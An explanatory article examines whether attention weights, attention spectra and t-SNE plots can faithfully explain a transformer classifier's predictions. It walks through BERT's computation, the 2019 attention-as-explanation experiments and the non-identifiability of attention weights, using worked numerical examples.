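# Can attention weights and t-SNE plots explain why a transformer classifies a text as it does?

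## What are attention weights and t-SNE plots, and what would it mean for them to explain a prediction?

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as spam or not spam, a topic, or a positive or negative opinion. Many classifiers are transformers, a kind of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer turns each word into a list of numbers and then repeatedly mixes these lists in proportions that it computes for each text. These proportions, called attention weights, are numbers between 0 and 1 attached to words, so people who want to know why a classifier gave a label often look at them first. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models". A t-SNE plot shows each list of numbers as a point on a flat map, where one can see whether texts with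 the same label are close together.

To judge either picture, we have to know which part of the computation its numbers come from. The easiest way to find out is to follow one short text from input to prediction.

### One review through the network

As an example, we can follow a classifier built on BERT as it processes the four-word film review "slow but never dull". BERT is a transformer that Devlin, Chang and colleagues trained at Google on books and Wikipedia (*BERT*, 2018). The smaller of its two versions has 12 layers. The text is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words like these four are usually single tokens. BERT also adds a classification token before the text and a separator token after it, so the network processes six tokens.

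Each token then receives an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. It is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one that marks which sentence it belongs to when the input is a pair. Without the position vector, the network could not distinguish "slow but never dull" from "dull but never slow".

The mixing happens in attention heads. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so produces a query, a key and a value vector, each with 64 numbers in this version of BERT. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key (multiply entry by entry, then add up) is a score for how much the first token should draw on the second. With the queries, keys and value vectors stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the head computes

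A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), and its output is AV,

where d is the number of entries in a query or key. Softmax takes the exponential of every score in a row and divides by the row's total, which leaves positive weights that sum to 1. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push softmax into a region where training makes very slow progress. The table A is the attention matrix, here six rows by six columns.

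Suppose, for example, that for "dull" one head's query has a dot product of 16 with the key of "never", 8 with the key of "dull" itself, and 0 with the other four. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and, for each of the other four, 1, which add up to 14.11. Dividing each exponential by this total gives "never" a weight of 0.52, "dull" 0.19, and each of the others 0.07. The head's output for "dull" is 0.52 times the value vector of "never", plus 0.19 times the value vector of "dull", plus 0.07 times each of the other value vectors. When researchers say that "dull" attends to "never", they mean only this weighted sum.

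Each layer has twelve heads that do this in parallel, each with its own matrices. The layer joins their outputs, multiplies them by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the token's existing vector. This addition, called the residual connection, lets the token keep its earlier content as it gains new content. A feed-forward layer, which is a small network, then processes each token separately, expanding its vector to 3,072 numbers and shrinking it back to 768. The layer adds this result to the token's vector too, and a normalisation step after each addition keeps the numbers in a steady range. The attention weights do not record what happens in the feed-forward step.

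A token's hidden state is the vector that represents it after a given layer. The first layer blends some of "never" into the hidden state at the position of "dull". In the second layer, a large attention weight on that position is therefore already a weight on a mixture of words, and the mixing continues for ten more layers.

The classifier predicts the label using only the last hidden state of the classification token. Devlin and colleagues call this state C and add a new matrix W with one row per label, so that the label probabilities are softmax(CWᵀ). If the review's two scores are 1.5 for positive and −1.5 for negative, the classifier gives the positive label a probability of 0.95.

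Twelve layers of twelve heads make 144 attention matrices, each with 36 entries, so a four-word review yields 5,184 attention weights. A heatmap that fits on a page can show only a selection or an average of these, so someone has to choose what to show, and can choose badly. In the last layer, for example, only the classification token's row can affect the label, because the classifier discards the other five final states. A last-layer heatmap of the row for "dull" would show weights that cannot have affected the label.

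BERT is an encoder, so every token can attend to every other token, on its left or its right. GPT-style models are decoders, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A decoder sets the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, and softmax turns these into zeros above the diagonal of A. The hidden state of "slow" in a decoder therefore can't contain anything about "never dull". A classifier built on a decoder usually uses the hidden state of the last token, because only that position has access to the whole review. Much of the research on attention concerns decoders that generate text, and its findings may not carry over to a BERT-style classifier, whose attention matrices also have nonzero weights above the diagonal.

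### The three displays

An attention heatmap colours each cell of an attention matrix, or each word of the text, more strongly when its weight is larger. It shows how one head, or an average of several heads, distributed its weights on one input, but not the value vectors that those weights multiply.

The spectrum of an attention matrix is the list of its eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks the directions it does not turn. Some researchers use singular values, which are related stretching factors. The spectrum has as many numbers as there are tokens, but none of them belongs to a particular word. Researchers often transform the matrix before computing its spectrum. In *Geometry of Reason*, Noël (2026) averages each attention matrix with its mirror image, so that every pair of tokens shares one symmetric link, and combines the heads of a layer. Noël then computes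 the eigenvalues of the resulting network's Laplacian, a matrix with each token's total link strength on the diagonal, minus the links. The second-smallest eigenvalue measures how well connected the tokens are. Noël uses this and related quantities to sort valid from invalid mathematical proofs run through decoder language models, a diagnostic task quite different from explaining why a model gave a film review its label.

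A t-SNE plot shows many texts, each as one point, usually coloured by its label. The algorithm, introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008), places the points so that texts with similar vectors tend to end up close together, and it gives much less priority to preserving larger distances. In a typical use, *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) reduces the classification token's 768 numbers at each layer to two, with the perplexity (roughly, the number of neighbours per point) set to 30, and colours each sentence by its grammatical construction.

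### What "why this label?" can mean

Somebody who asks why the review came out positive may want to know which words mattered. An attribution addresses this by giving each token a score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, phrase the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" In an example from *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining transformers, a BERT emotion classifier labels a sentence as joy, and the attribution assigns most of the credit to the word "thrilled". For the film review, one could score "never" by deleting it and measuring how far the probability of "positive" falls. Replacing the word with a neutral one can give a different score, so even this simple method requires a choice. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

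A developer who wants to repair the classifier probably wants to know instead which internal parts mattered, such as heads, layers or feed-forward steps. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out that, because of the residual connections, a decoder's final scores can be written as a sum with one term for each head, each feed-forward layer and the original embedding. They also cite early studies in which researchers removed a significant fraction of a model's heads with little loss of performance, which suggests that a head can have a striking attention pattern and still be dispensable.

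Researchers usually test what information the hidden states hold with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as sentiment or part of speech, from those states. If the probe succeeds, the states contain the information, but the rest of the network may not use it. For example, the hidden state at "dull" very likely encodes that the word is an adjective, yet the label may not depend on this at all.

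Much confusion comes from using a display that bears on one of these questions to answer another. Authors usually present a heatmap as showing which words mattered, but it shows a setting of an internal part of the model, and it takes a further argument to get from that part to the words. A spectrum also describes a part. A t-SNE plot concerns the information in the hidden states across a whole collection of texts, and no words appear on it. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes local explanations, which account for one decision, from global ones, which describe the model's behaviour in general. Explaining why a text received its label requires a local explanation, and a t-SNE plot of two thousand reviews provides at best a global one.

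### Convincing or correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. A heatmap that darkens "never dull" is plausible at a glance, but reading the review can't show whether it is faithful, because that depends on what the network did.

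Jacovi and Goldberg show that an explanation can help people without being faithful by imagining a deliberately misleading heatmap. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who work with this system will make better decisions, because they learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. So neither human approval nor improved human performance is evidence of faithfulness. Confusing them with faithfulness can do harm. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, may be worse off than a judge with no explanation.

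Published work still often confuses plausibility with faithfulness. *BanglaSentNet* (2025), which presents a hybrid neural network for sentiment in Bangla, includes a figure in which the word for "excellent" has an attention weight of 0.250. The paper treats this as a demonstration of interpretability because the model attends to relevant tokens "consistent with human intuition". This shows that the weights are plausible, not that they are faithful. Agreement with intuition isn't always desirable either, because a faithful heatmap of a bad classifier should look wrong. If a network had learned to call every review containing "but" positive, the faithful heatmap for "slow but never dull" would highlight "but", even though most people would prefer an unfaithful heatmap that matched their intuition.

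Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input than treat faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. They allow that heatmaps might be good enough for film reviews and still fail for question answering. This standard is sensible, but it means that good results for a heatmap on one model and task are only weak evidence that it will be faithful on another. In 2019, researchers began to dispute whether attention explains predictions, mostly in recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer.

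### Seeing a pattern and changing it

All three displays are observations of the values the network computed while classifying a text. Suppose one head always puts a large weight on "never" when a review containing "never dull" is classified as positive. This head may carry the negation to the classification token and so raise the probability of "positive". Or other heads and the feed-forward layers may determine the label, while this head reacts to the same phrase without affecting the label. The heatmap would be identical in both cases.

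An intervention can test whether the head contributes to the prediction. One runs the review again, replaces this head's output with its output on a neutral review, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and compares the probabilities. The probability of "positive" should fall if the head matters in the way the heatmap suggests, and barely change if the head plays no part in the prediction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference between observation and intervention in Judea Pearl's notation. An observation compares p(y | h), the probability of output y when the hidden state happens to be h, with p(y). An intervention measures p(y | do(h := h′)), the probability of y after someone has set the state to h′. Observation and intervention can give different results whenever something earlier in the network influences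 both the state and the output, and in a transformer the input text influences nearly everything.

An intervention's result holds only for the change made and the texts tested. Ferrando and colleagues note that later parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing one, so a head that normally matters can seem unimportant when it is removed.

By this standard, a t-SNE plot supports a fairly modest claim. The transformer sentiment classifier in *NDT* (2026) produces compact clusters on such plots, one per class, and the paper takes them as "further confirming its ability to capture discriminative features". If the plot is reliable, this observation roughly supports the claim that the label can be read off the hidden states. Joshi and colleagues would accept the claim that a property is decodable from a layer, but not the claim that the layer computes it. The plot also leaves open why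 a particular review landed among the positives.

Observing a model may reveal little about the effect of changing it. Li (2026) shows this in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, using GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B, which are decoder language models, not classifiers. Li computed many numerical summaries of every attention head, including eigenvalues, and checked whether any could predict which heads the model most depends on, as measured by removing them. None could, in any of the three models.

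## What did the first tests of attention as explanation find?

The 2019 dispute was mostly about networks much simpler than BERT. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly tested bidirectional LSTMs with a single attention layer. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time and updates a vector at each word. A bidirectional LSTM does this from both ends and joins the two vectors at each word into that word's hidden state. In "slow but never dull", the hidden state at "but" therefore contains information about "slow" from one direction and "never dull" from the other.

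The attention layer comes after all this and passes a weighted sum of the hidden states to a final layer, which outputs the label probabilities. So each word has just one attention weight, and only the final layer comes between the weights and the label. This should make the model's predictions the easiest kind to explain with a heatmap.

Jain and Wallace trained such networks on seven English data sets with two labels each. Two were film reviews (single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST, and longer reviews from IMDB). The others were tweets about drug side effects, hockey and baseball posts from 20 Newsgroups, world and business stories from AG News, and two sets of hospital discharge summaries, labelled for diabetes and for type of anemia. The average text had 19 words in SST and 2,188 in the anemia set. They also trained networks on question answering and on natural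 language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wanted to know whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether different weights would have led to a different prediction.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two scores. A word's gradient score measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Its leave-one-out score measures how much deleting the word changes the prediction. They compared rankings of the words in a text using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

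For the LSTMs, the mean tau between attention and gradients was about 0.37 on IMDB, so the two rankings agreed on a little over two thirds of the word pairs. On the hockey and baseball posts, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other, barely better than chance. On the other classification sets, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.47. The mean tau between attention and leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. On IMDB, the correlation was statistically significant for nearly every review, but only because long reviews contain so many word pairs that even a weak correlation is significant.

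When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple averaging encoder, which transforms each word's vector without mixing in other words, the mean tau between attention and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification sets. Part of this rise is built into the measure. If a hidden state depends on only one word and the attention weights are fixed, that word's gradient is its attention weight multiplied by a factor for the word itself, so the two rankings are almost bound to be similar. But leave-one-out scores don't have this built-in link, and their tau with attention was also about 0.375 higher on average with the averaging encoder. The LSTM's mixing of words therefore seems to be the main reason for its weaker correlations. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, illustrate this mixing with a hidden state at "movie" that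 comes 80% from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good".

Jain and Wallace compare attention with gradients but acknowledge that gradients are not the ground truth. They point out, however, that gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention, except on the inference task. In the best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter call the correlation experiments convincing and criticize other parts of the paper.

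Later work questioned whether agreement with other methods is a good test of attention. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared a wider range of attribution methods and found low agreement among them, particularly on a transformer. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) concluded that if established methods don't agree with one another, nobody should expect attention to agree with them. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, argued that using agreement as a test assumes that one of the methods is already nearly ideal.

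This objection is right about gradients as a general yardstick, but the leave-one-out result still counts against the heatmap. Gradient and leave-one-out scores both concern how the output changes when a word changes, so it is unsurprising that they agree. An attention weight is something different, a hidden state's share in a sum. Someone who uses a heatmap to learn whether the label depended on a word wants to know the effect of changing that word. Deleting the word tests this fairly directly, and in these LSTMs the attention weights predicted the result poorly. If the heatmap is used to answer a different question, a low tau proves much less.

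### Swapping "waste" for "was"

Jain and Wallace's more famous experiments changed only the network's attention weights. In one negative IMDB review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the network gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive, and the attention heatmap highlighted "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that highlighted "was" instead and still gave 0.01. Even randomly shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

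For the shuffling test, they permuted each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In every data set, some texts had one word with a large weight, but shuffling the weights changed the output little. They also searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets put no weight on the same words. For many texts, the search came close to this maximum.

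A little algebra explains why this is so easy. For a two-label classifier, write αₜ for the attention weight of word t, hₜ for its hidden state and θ for the final layer's parameters. The score that the network turns into a probability is

θ · Σ αₜhₜ = Σ αₜ(θ · hₜ).

It is a weighted average of one number per word, θ · hₜ. Changing the weights can matter only if these numbers differ.

Suppose a network that processes each word separately assigns the three words of "slow but wonderful" the numbers −2, 0 and 4, with attention weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The weighted average is 3.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95 for "positive". If we swap the weights of "slow" and "wonderful", the average falls to −1.2 and the probability to 0.23. If an LSTM instead mixes information from the whole phrase into each hidden state, so that the numbers are 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, the probability is about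 0.95 whatever the weights are.

Other researchers have found evidence that LSTMs behave like this. Bibal and colleagues report that Tutek and Šnajder found that all the words in such networks had roughly the same influence on the prediction. They also report that Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to produce hidden states that differed more from one another, and found that the attention weights became more faithful.

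Even where the numbers differ, many sets of attention weights can give the same prediction for a long text. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that an average IMDB review has 179 tokens, whose weights the classifier combines into a single number. Keeping this number fixed and the sum of the weights at 1 puts only two constraints on the 179 weights. For a related reason, a transformer head can also produce the same output from different sets of weights. When a prediction is confident, the probability also changes little with the underlying score. For example, raising the score by half a point moves a probability of 0.01 only to about 0.016.

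The diabetes data were an exception. When the network had predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction a lot, and adversarial weights were hard to find. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these summaries are very reliable signs of the disease, so the predicted probability drops if the network puts too little weight on them. The prediction did depend on the attention weights in this case, as people had hoped, but nobody could have told this from the heatmap alone.

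### Removing the most attended parts

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, worked independently of Jain and Wallace and tested a weaker claim. They asked only whether attention identifies the important hidden states among those that the attention layer combines, not whether it identifies the important words. Their networks sorted Yahoo questions by topic and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, with five or ten possible labels. The final attention layer was over all the words in some networks and over sentences in others.

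To remove a hidden state, Serrano and Smith set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum of hidden states would have shrunk to sizes that never occurred in training.

The results for single items were mildly encouraging. Removing the item with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, and where it didn't, the two weights tended to be close. But even when two weights differed by 0.4, removing either item often had almost the same effect. Removing the top item usually didn't change the label, even in networks with attention over sentences, which typically had ten or fewer sentences to weigh.

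Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention, largest first, until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They also tried a random order and an order based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. The attention order often did better than the random order but clearly worse than the gradient order. In each of the 16 networks whose encoder mixes words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In ten of the 16, it needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts.

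The test somewhat favors the gradient order, because it changes items' weights and the gradient order ranks items by how strongly the decision responds to such changes. Still, the gradient order often found a smaller decisive set than attention did, which is enough to show that attention doesn't pick out the smallest one. Attention did somewhat better at identifying a single decisive item. In 14 of the 24 networks, removing only the top item changed the label more often when attention had picked the item than when the gradient had.

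Attention weights may be a weak guide to importance partly because they have no sign, so they don't show whether a word counts for or against a label. In "slow but wonderful", a network may put a large weight on "slow" even though the word counts against the positive label, and removing it would make the network more confident in that label. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that they tested importance for the predicted label, and that a large weight might instead mark something that influences any of the labels.

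The encoder also mattered a lot here. Networks with recurrent encoders often kept their label until Serrano and Smith had removed a very large share of the words. The label changed much sooner in networks whose encoders mix only neighbouring words, and sooner still in networks with no encoder. In the networks without an encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient did, or better. This matches the results for Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder. Both pairs of researchers found that attention weights are most informative about words when each hidden state still represents its own word, which is rarely true of networks people would want to use.

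### Would a trained network ever produce such weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection is that Jain and Wallace didn't show that any single trained network would produce all of their adversarial weights. In a working network, trained parameters compute the attention weights from the text, and the other layers have adapted to those weights during training. Jain and Wallace bypassed these parameters and searched for new weights separately for each text.

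To find out how far a real network could go, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second LSTM on the whole data set to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, its training minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b).

The first term is the distance between the predictions of the new network a and the original network b, and the second measures how different their attention weights are. A larger λ puts more emphasis on making the weights different.

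On IMDB, this adversary reached an average divergence of 0.615, not far below the maximum, while its predictions differed from the original's by 0.022 on average. Its F1 score, which measures accuracy on the positive class from 0 to 1, was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. SST was also easy to manipulate. Diabetes was harder, since the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.690 by the time the divergence reached 0.646.

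Wiegreffe and Pinter say that Jain and Wallace considerably exaggerated how easy attention is to manipulate, because changing the weights separately for each text produced much larger divergences than training an adversarial model did, for the same change in prediction. In a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the first method put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary spread it over several. But their own results confirm, as they acknowledge, that networks with very different attention heatmaps can make nearly the same predictions.

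Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight ordinary networks from different random starting points to see how much attention varies without an adversary. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST. They varied a great deal on texts about patients without diabetes, so large divergences on those texts are not very remarkable. Jain and Wallace lacked this useful baseline, but it can't show whether any of the eight heatmaps is faithful, because the networks may have reached their predictions in different ways.

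The same problem limits what one can conclude from the trained adversary. If two networks attend differently but agree on the label, one can't tell from the label which words a network attended to. The heatmap of the original network could still be an accurate account of that network, just as a correct description of one sorting program stays correct when another program gets identical results by a different method.

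Jain and Wallace's experiment is cruder, but it is better evidence about the original network. A test of whether the weights matter has to set them to values that the network wouldn't have produced. Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed, so any change in the output must have come from the weights. When the output barely changes, the weights did little to determine the label for that text. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right, however, that the adversarial weights don't explain the prediction equally well. The network put its weight on "waste", so a heatmap that highlights "was" is inaccurate.

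Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) reject this kind of experiment for a different reason. In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, they argue that a causal explanation requires "surgical" interventions, which change one variable while keeping the other relevant ones constant. They think this is impossible for attention because the layers before it also shape the result, and they conclude that attention weights alone can never explain a prediction causally. Their argument is strong for claims about words, since a word affects both the hidden states and the weights. But it seems to go too far for the narrower claim that the weights affected the output. Testing that claim requires keeping the hidden states constant, which Jain and Wallace did.

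### Is attention needed, and does it pick useful words?

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the networks needed attention. They trained LSTMs with equal attention weights and compared their F1 scores with those of LSTMs that learned the weights. On AG News the score was 0.964 with learned attention and 0.960 with equal weights. On 20 Newsgroups it was 0.942 against 0.934. The difference was larger on IMDB (0.902 against 0.879), anemia (0.938 against 0.899) and diabetes (0.775 against 0.706). They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets.

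This is a sensible check to run before making a heatmap, and it may explain why attention and gradients were so weakly related on 20 Newsgroups. But a network trained with equal weights has learned to classify without attention, and the original network may still depend on it. The choice of data sets also looks a bit arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter kept SST as a borderline case, although equal weights lowered the score there by only 0.009, almost the same as on 20 Newsgroups.

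In their most original test, they used the attention weights of an LSTM to guide a simpler network. This network processes every word separately, so it can't mix words, and it combines the results using weights that the experimenters supply. If the LSTM's weights identify informative words, they should help. The F1 scores were:

| Data set | Equal weights | Weights the simple network learned | Weights from the LSTM | Weights from the trained adversary |
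|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the LSTM's weights beat both equal weights and the simple network's own learned weights. The adversary's weights did much worse than equal weights on SST and IMDB, and did badly overall except on Anemia, where they matched the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this exception to the dataset's large share of positive cases and to a few telling words that are hard for an adversary to avoid. The adversary's weights were also closer to the original ones there.

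So the learned weights aren't arbitrary, and they aren't equivalent to the adversarial ones. But the test shows only that the weights point to words that are useful for the task, not that the LSTM relied on those words. A linguist's list of sentiment words might also help the simple network without explaining anything about the LSTM. The weights could even reveal the LSTM's classification to the simple network, because the LSTM computes them after processing the whole review and could put more weight on favourable words whenever the review as a whole is favourable. On SST, the learned weights scored only slightly higher than equal weights, at 0.824 against 0.812.

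### Must an explanation be unique?

Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a heatmap that could have highlighted either is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". Grimsley and colleagues agree that an explanation doesn't become wrong just because another one exists.

They are right that an explanation should not have to be unique. The writer of the same review mentions thinking about leaving the theater or going to sleep. Either remark would justify a negative label, and an explanation that cited only one would be incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace would prefer the network to highlight every sufficient reason, but they concede that some users may be satisfied with one.

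Their argument is stronger if it doesn't rely on uniqueness. Saying that the network classified the review as negative because it attended to "waste" suggests that attending elsewhere would have made a difference. The shuffling experiment tests this directly, and for this review it isn't true. The attention weights don't show whether the word "waste" itself mattered. It may have, because the LSTM could have carried its content into many other hidden states before the attention layer.

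Authors who cite Wiegreffe and Pinter to defend their heatmaps still need evidence from their own model. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) repeats the argument that attention need not be the only explanation, but it also removes the sentences with the highest attention scores and checks how the predictions change, which is the right kind of test. Serrano and Smith's results suggest also removing other sentences for comparison, since another ranking often identifies the sentences that matter to the prediction better than attention does.

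The evidence is rather good for a more modest claim, that hidden states ranked higher by attention tend to carry more information about the output. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) measured this information on most of Jain and Wallace's data sets. They grouped the hidden states by attention rank across all the texts in a data set and compared the ranks with the amount of information. For bidirectional LSTMs with additive attention, the type in Jain and Wallace's main results, the correlation averaged 0.92 on a version of Kendall's tau that gives more importance to the top ranks. It fell by at most 0.09 for adversaries trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method.

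This result fits the earlier ones, even though it seems to vindicate attention. The adversary attends to different words from the original network, but in both networks the most attended hidden states tend to be the most informative. Two heatmaps can therefore highlight different words while both correctly identify the informative hidden states. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't connected the hidden states to the input words, which are what people read a heatmap to learn about. Their result is also an average over many texts, so it doesn't establish that the weights are right for a particular review.

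### What recurrent networks leave open

None of these 2019 experiments used a transformer. Serrano and Smith warn that attention with several heads, or attention that computes a new vector for every token, may have different properties. Wen and colleagues' results also depended on the type of attention. The average tau across their encoders was 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention, which they adapted from transformers, and 0.80 for additive attention.

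How well attention explains a prediction may also depend on the task. Bibal and colleagues report that Vashishth and colleagues found attention in single-text classification to work much like a gate, a set of factors that only scale the hidden states up or down. Changing the weights did much more damage in translation and in tasks that compare two texts, and Vashishth and colleagues consider attention a better explanation there. They also found that the comparison with a gate does not hold for self-attention, the kind that transformers use, even with a single text. Jain and Wallace's figures don't show such a clear divide between tasks, since the tau with gradients on natural language inference was 0.36 to 0.42, about the same as for sentiment.

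Repeating the experiments on BERT isn't straightforward. In an LSTM with one attention layer, one can shuffle the attention weights without changing any hidden states. Shuffling the weights of a head in BERT's third layer changes the hidden states in the fourth layer and the attention weights that the network computes from them. The residual connections also carry each token's earlier content past the altered head.

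Researchers are still studying the question in new kinds of model. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the original debate relied mostly on classifiers and on measuring how sensitive their outputs were. Its experiments use decoder language models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2. The researchers first verify that an intervention has redistributed 16 to 24% of the attention, then test whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

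## Why can a word receive much attention and contribute little?

Some of the ways a transformer's attention weights can mislead follow directly from the formula for an attention head. The head's output is AV, the attention weights A multiplied by the value vectors V, but a heatmap shows only A.

Suppose that a head processes three tokens: a separator, "decent" and "superb". To keep the arithmetic short, let each value vector contain a single number: 0 for the separator, 1 for "decent" and 10 for "superb". If one row of the attention matrix is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the output for that row is

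0.98 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.11.

"Superb" contributes 0.10 of this and "decent" contributes 0.01. The separator gets 98% of the attention and contributes nothing. A heatmap of this row would be dark at the separator and equally pale at the two words, although "superb" contributes ten times as much as "decent".

If the row is (0.899, 0.100, 0.001) instead, the output is again 0.11, but now "decent" contributes 0.10 and "superb" contributes 0.01. The rest of the network receives only the output, so it would behave the same way in both cases.

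### Many sets of weights, one output

Many other rows of weights would give the same output. Adding a multiple of (9, −10, 1) to the weights keeps their sum at 1, because these three numbers add up to 0, and leaves the output unchanged, because 9 × 0 − 10 × 1 + 1 × 10 = 0. Going in either direction until a weight reaches zero gives every row between (0.89, 0.11, 0), where "decent" supplies the whole output, and (0.989, 0, 0.011), where "superb" does.

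Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that the same thing happens in any head once the text is long enough. Suppose a text has n tokens and each value vector has d numbers. Each row then has n weights. A different row gives the same output if it satisfies d equations, one for each number in the output, and one more equation keeps the sum at 1. If n is larger than d + 1, there are more weights than equations, so the weights can change in at least one direction without changing the output. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so a small enough step in that direction keeps every weight positive.

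In BERT's smaller version, d is 64, so this applies to texts of 66 tokens or more. The six tokens of "slow but never dull" are normally too few. A 179-token review has at least 114 independent directions of this kind.

Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if one can uniquely recover them from the head's output. Even when this condition fails, the network still computes one particular row of weights, which anyone can print. The proof shows only that part of the row may have no influence on anything that happens afterwards, and a heatmap doesn't show which part.

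### Can one remove the part that does nothing?

Brunner and colleagues split each row of attention weights into a component that gives zero when multiplied by the value vectors and a component perpendicular to it. They keep only the perpendicular component, which they call effective attention. For the row (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), this gives about (0, 0.001, 0.011). The separator now has a weight of about zero and "superb" has about ten times the weight of "decent", as one would want.

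They also tried this on BERT with Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Clark and colleagues had found that BERT's raw attention concentrates on separator tokens in the middle layers and on periods and commas in the last ones. Both peaks disappeared from effective attention. Raw and effective attention were identical for passages of fewer than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as the passages got longer.

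But the other row, (0.899, 0.100, 0.001), has the same effective attention, even though "decent" supplied most of the output there. Effective attention is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that produces the given output from the given value vectors. It therefore gives more weight to tokens with large values, whether or not the head used them. It can show that a large weight was irrelevant, but not which token supplied the output.

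Effective attention weights can also be negative, and they needn't add up to 1. Brunner and colleagues accept this and suggest that the signs may be informative. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, consider it a serious defect, because people find it hard to interpret a mixture with negative weights. Their alternative, efficient attention, uses a slightly different projection that also preserves the sum of the weights. They correctly show that the resulting weights add up to 1, give the same output as the original row, and are the same for every row with that output. They also offer a proof by induction that no weight can be negative, which would make efficient attention always a probability distribution.

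This last step is wrong. The counterexample isn't in their paper, but the three tokens above provide one that is easy to check. For one-number values, the projection is the row of the form a + b × value that has the right sum and the right output. That means solving

3a + 11b = 1 and 11a + 101b = 0.11,

which gives a = 0.5483 and b = −0.0586. The efficient attention is therefore about (0.548, 0.490, −0.038). It adds up to 1 and its output is 0.490 − 0.380 = 0.11, as it should be, but the weight of "superb" is negative.

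The proof is sound for two tokens. Naim and Asher extend it to three by setting one token aside and applying the two-token result to the other two. But that result assumes the remaining weights add up to 1, and here they add up to 1.038.

| | Separator (value 0) | "decent" (value 1) | "superb" (value 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One possible row of weights | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| What each token supplies | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
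| Another row, same output | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 1 |
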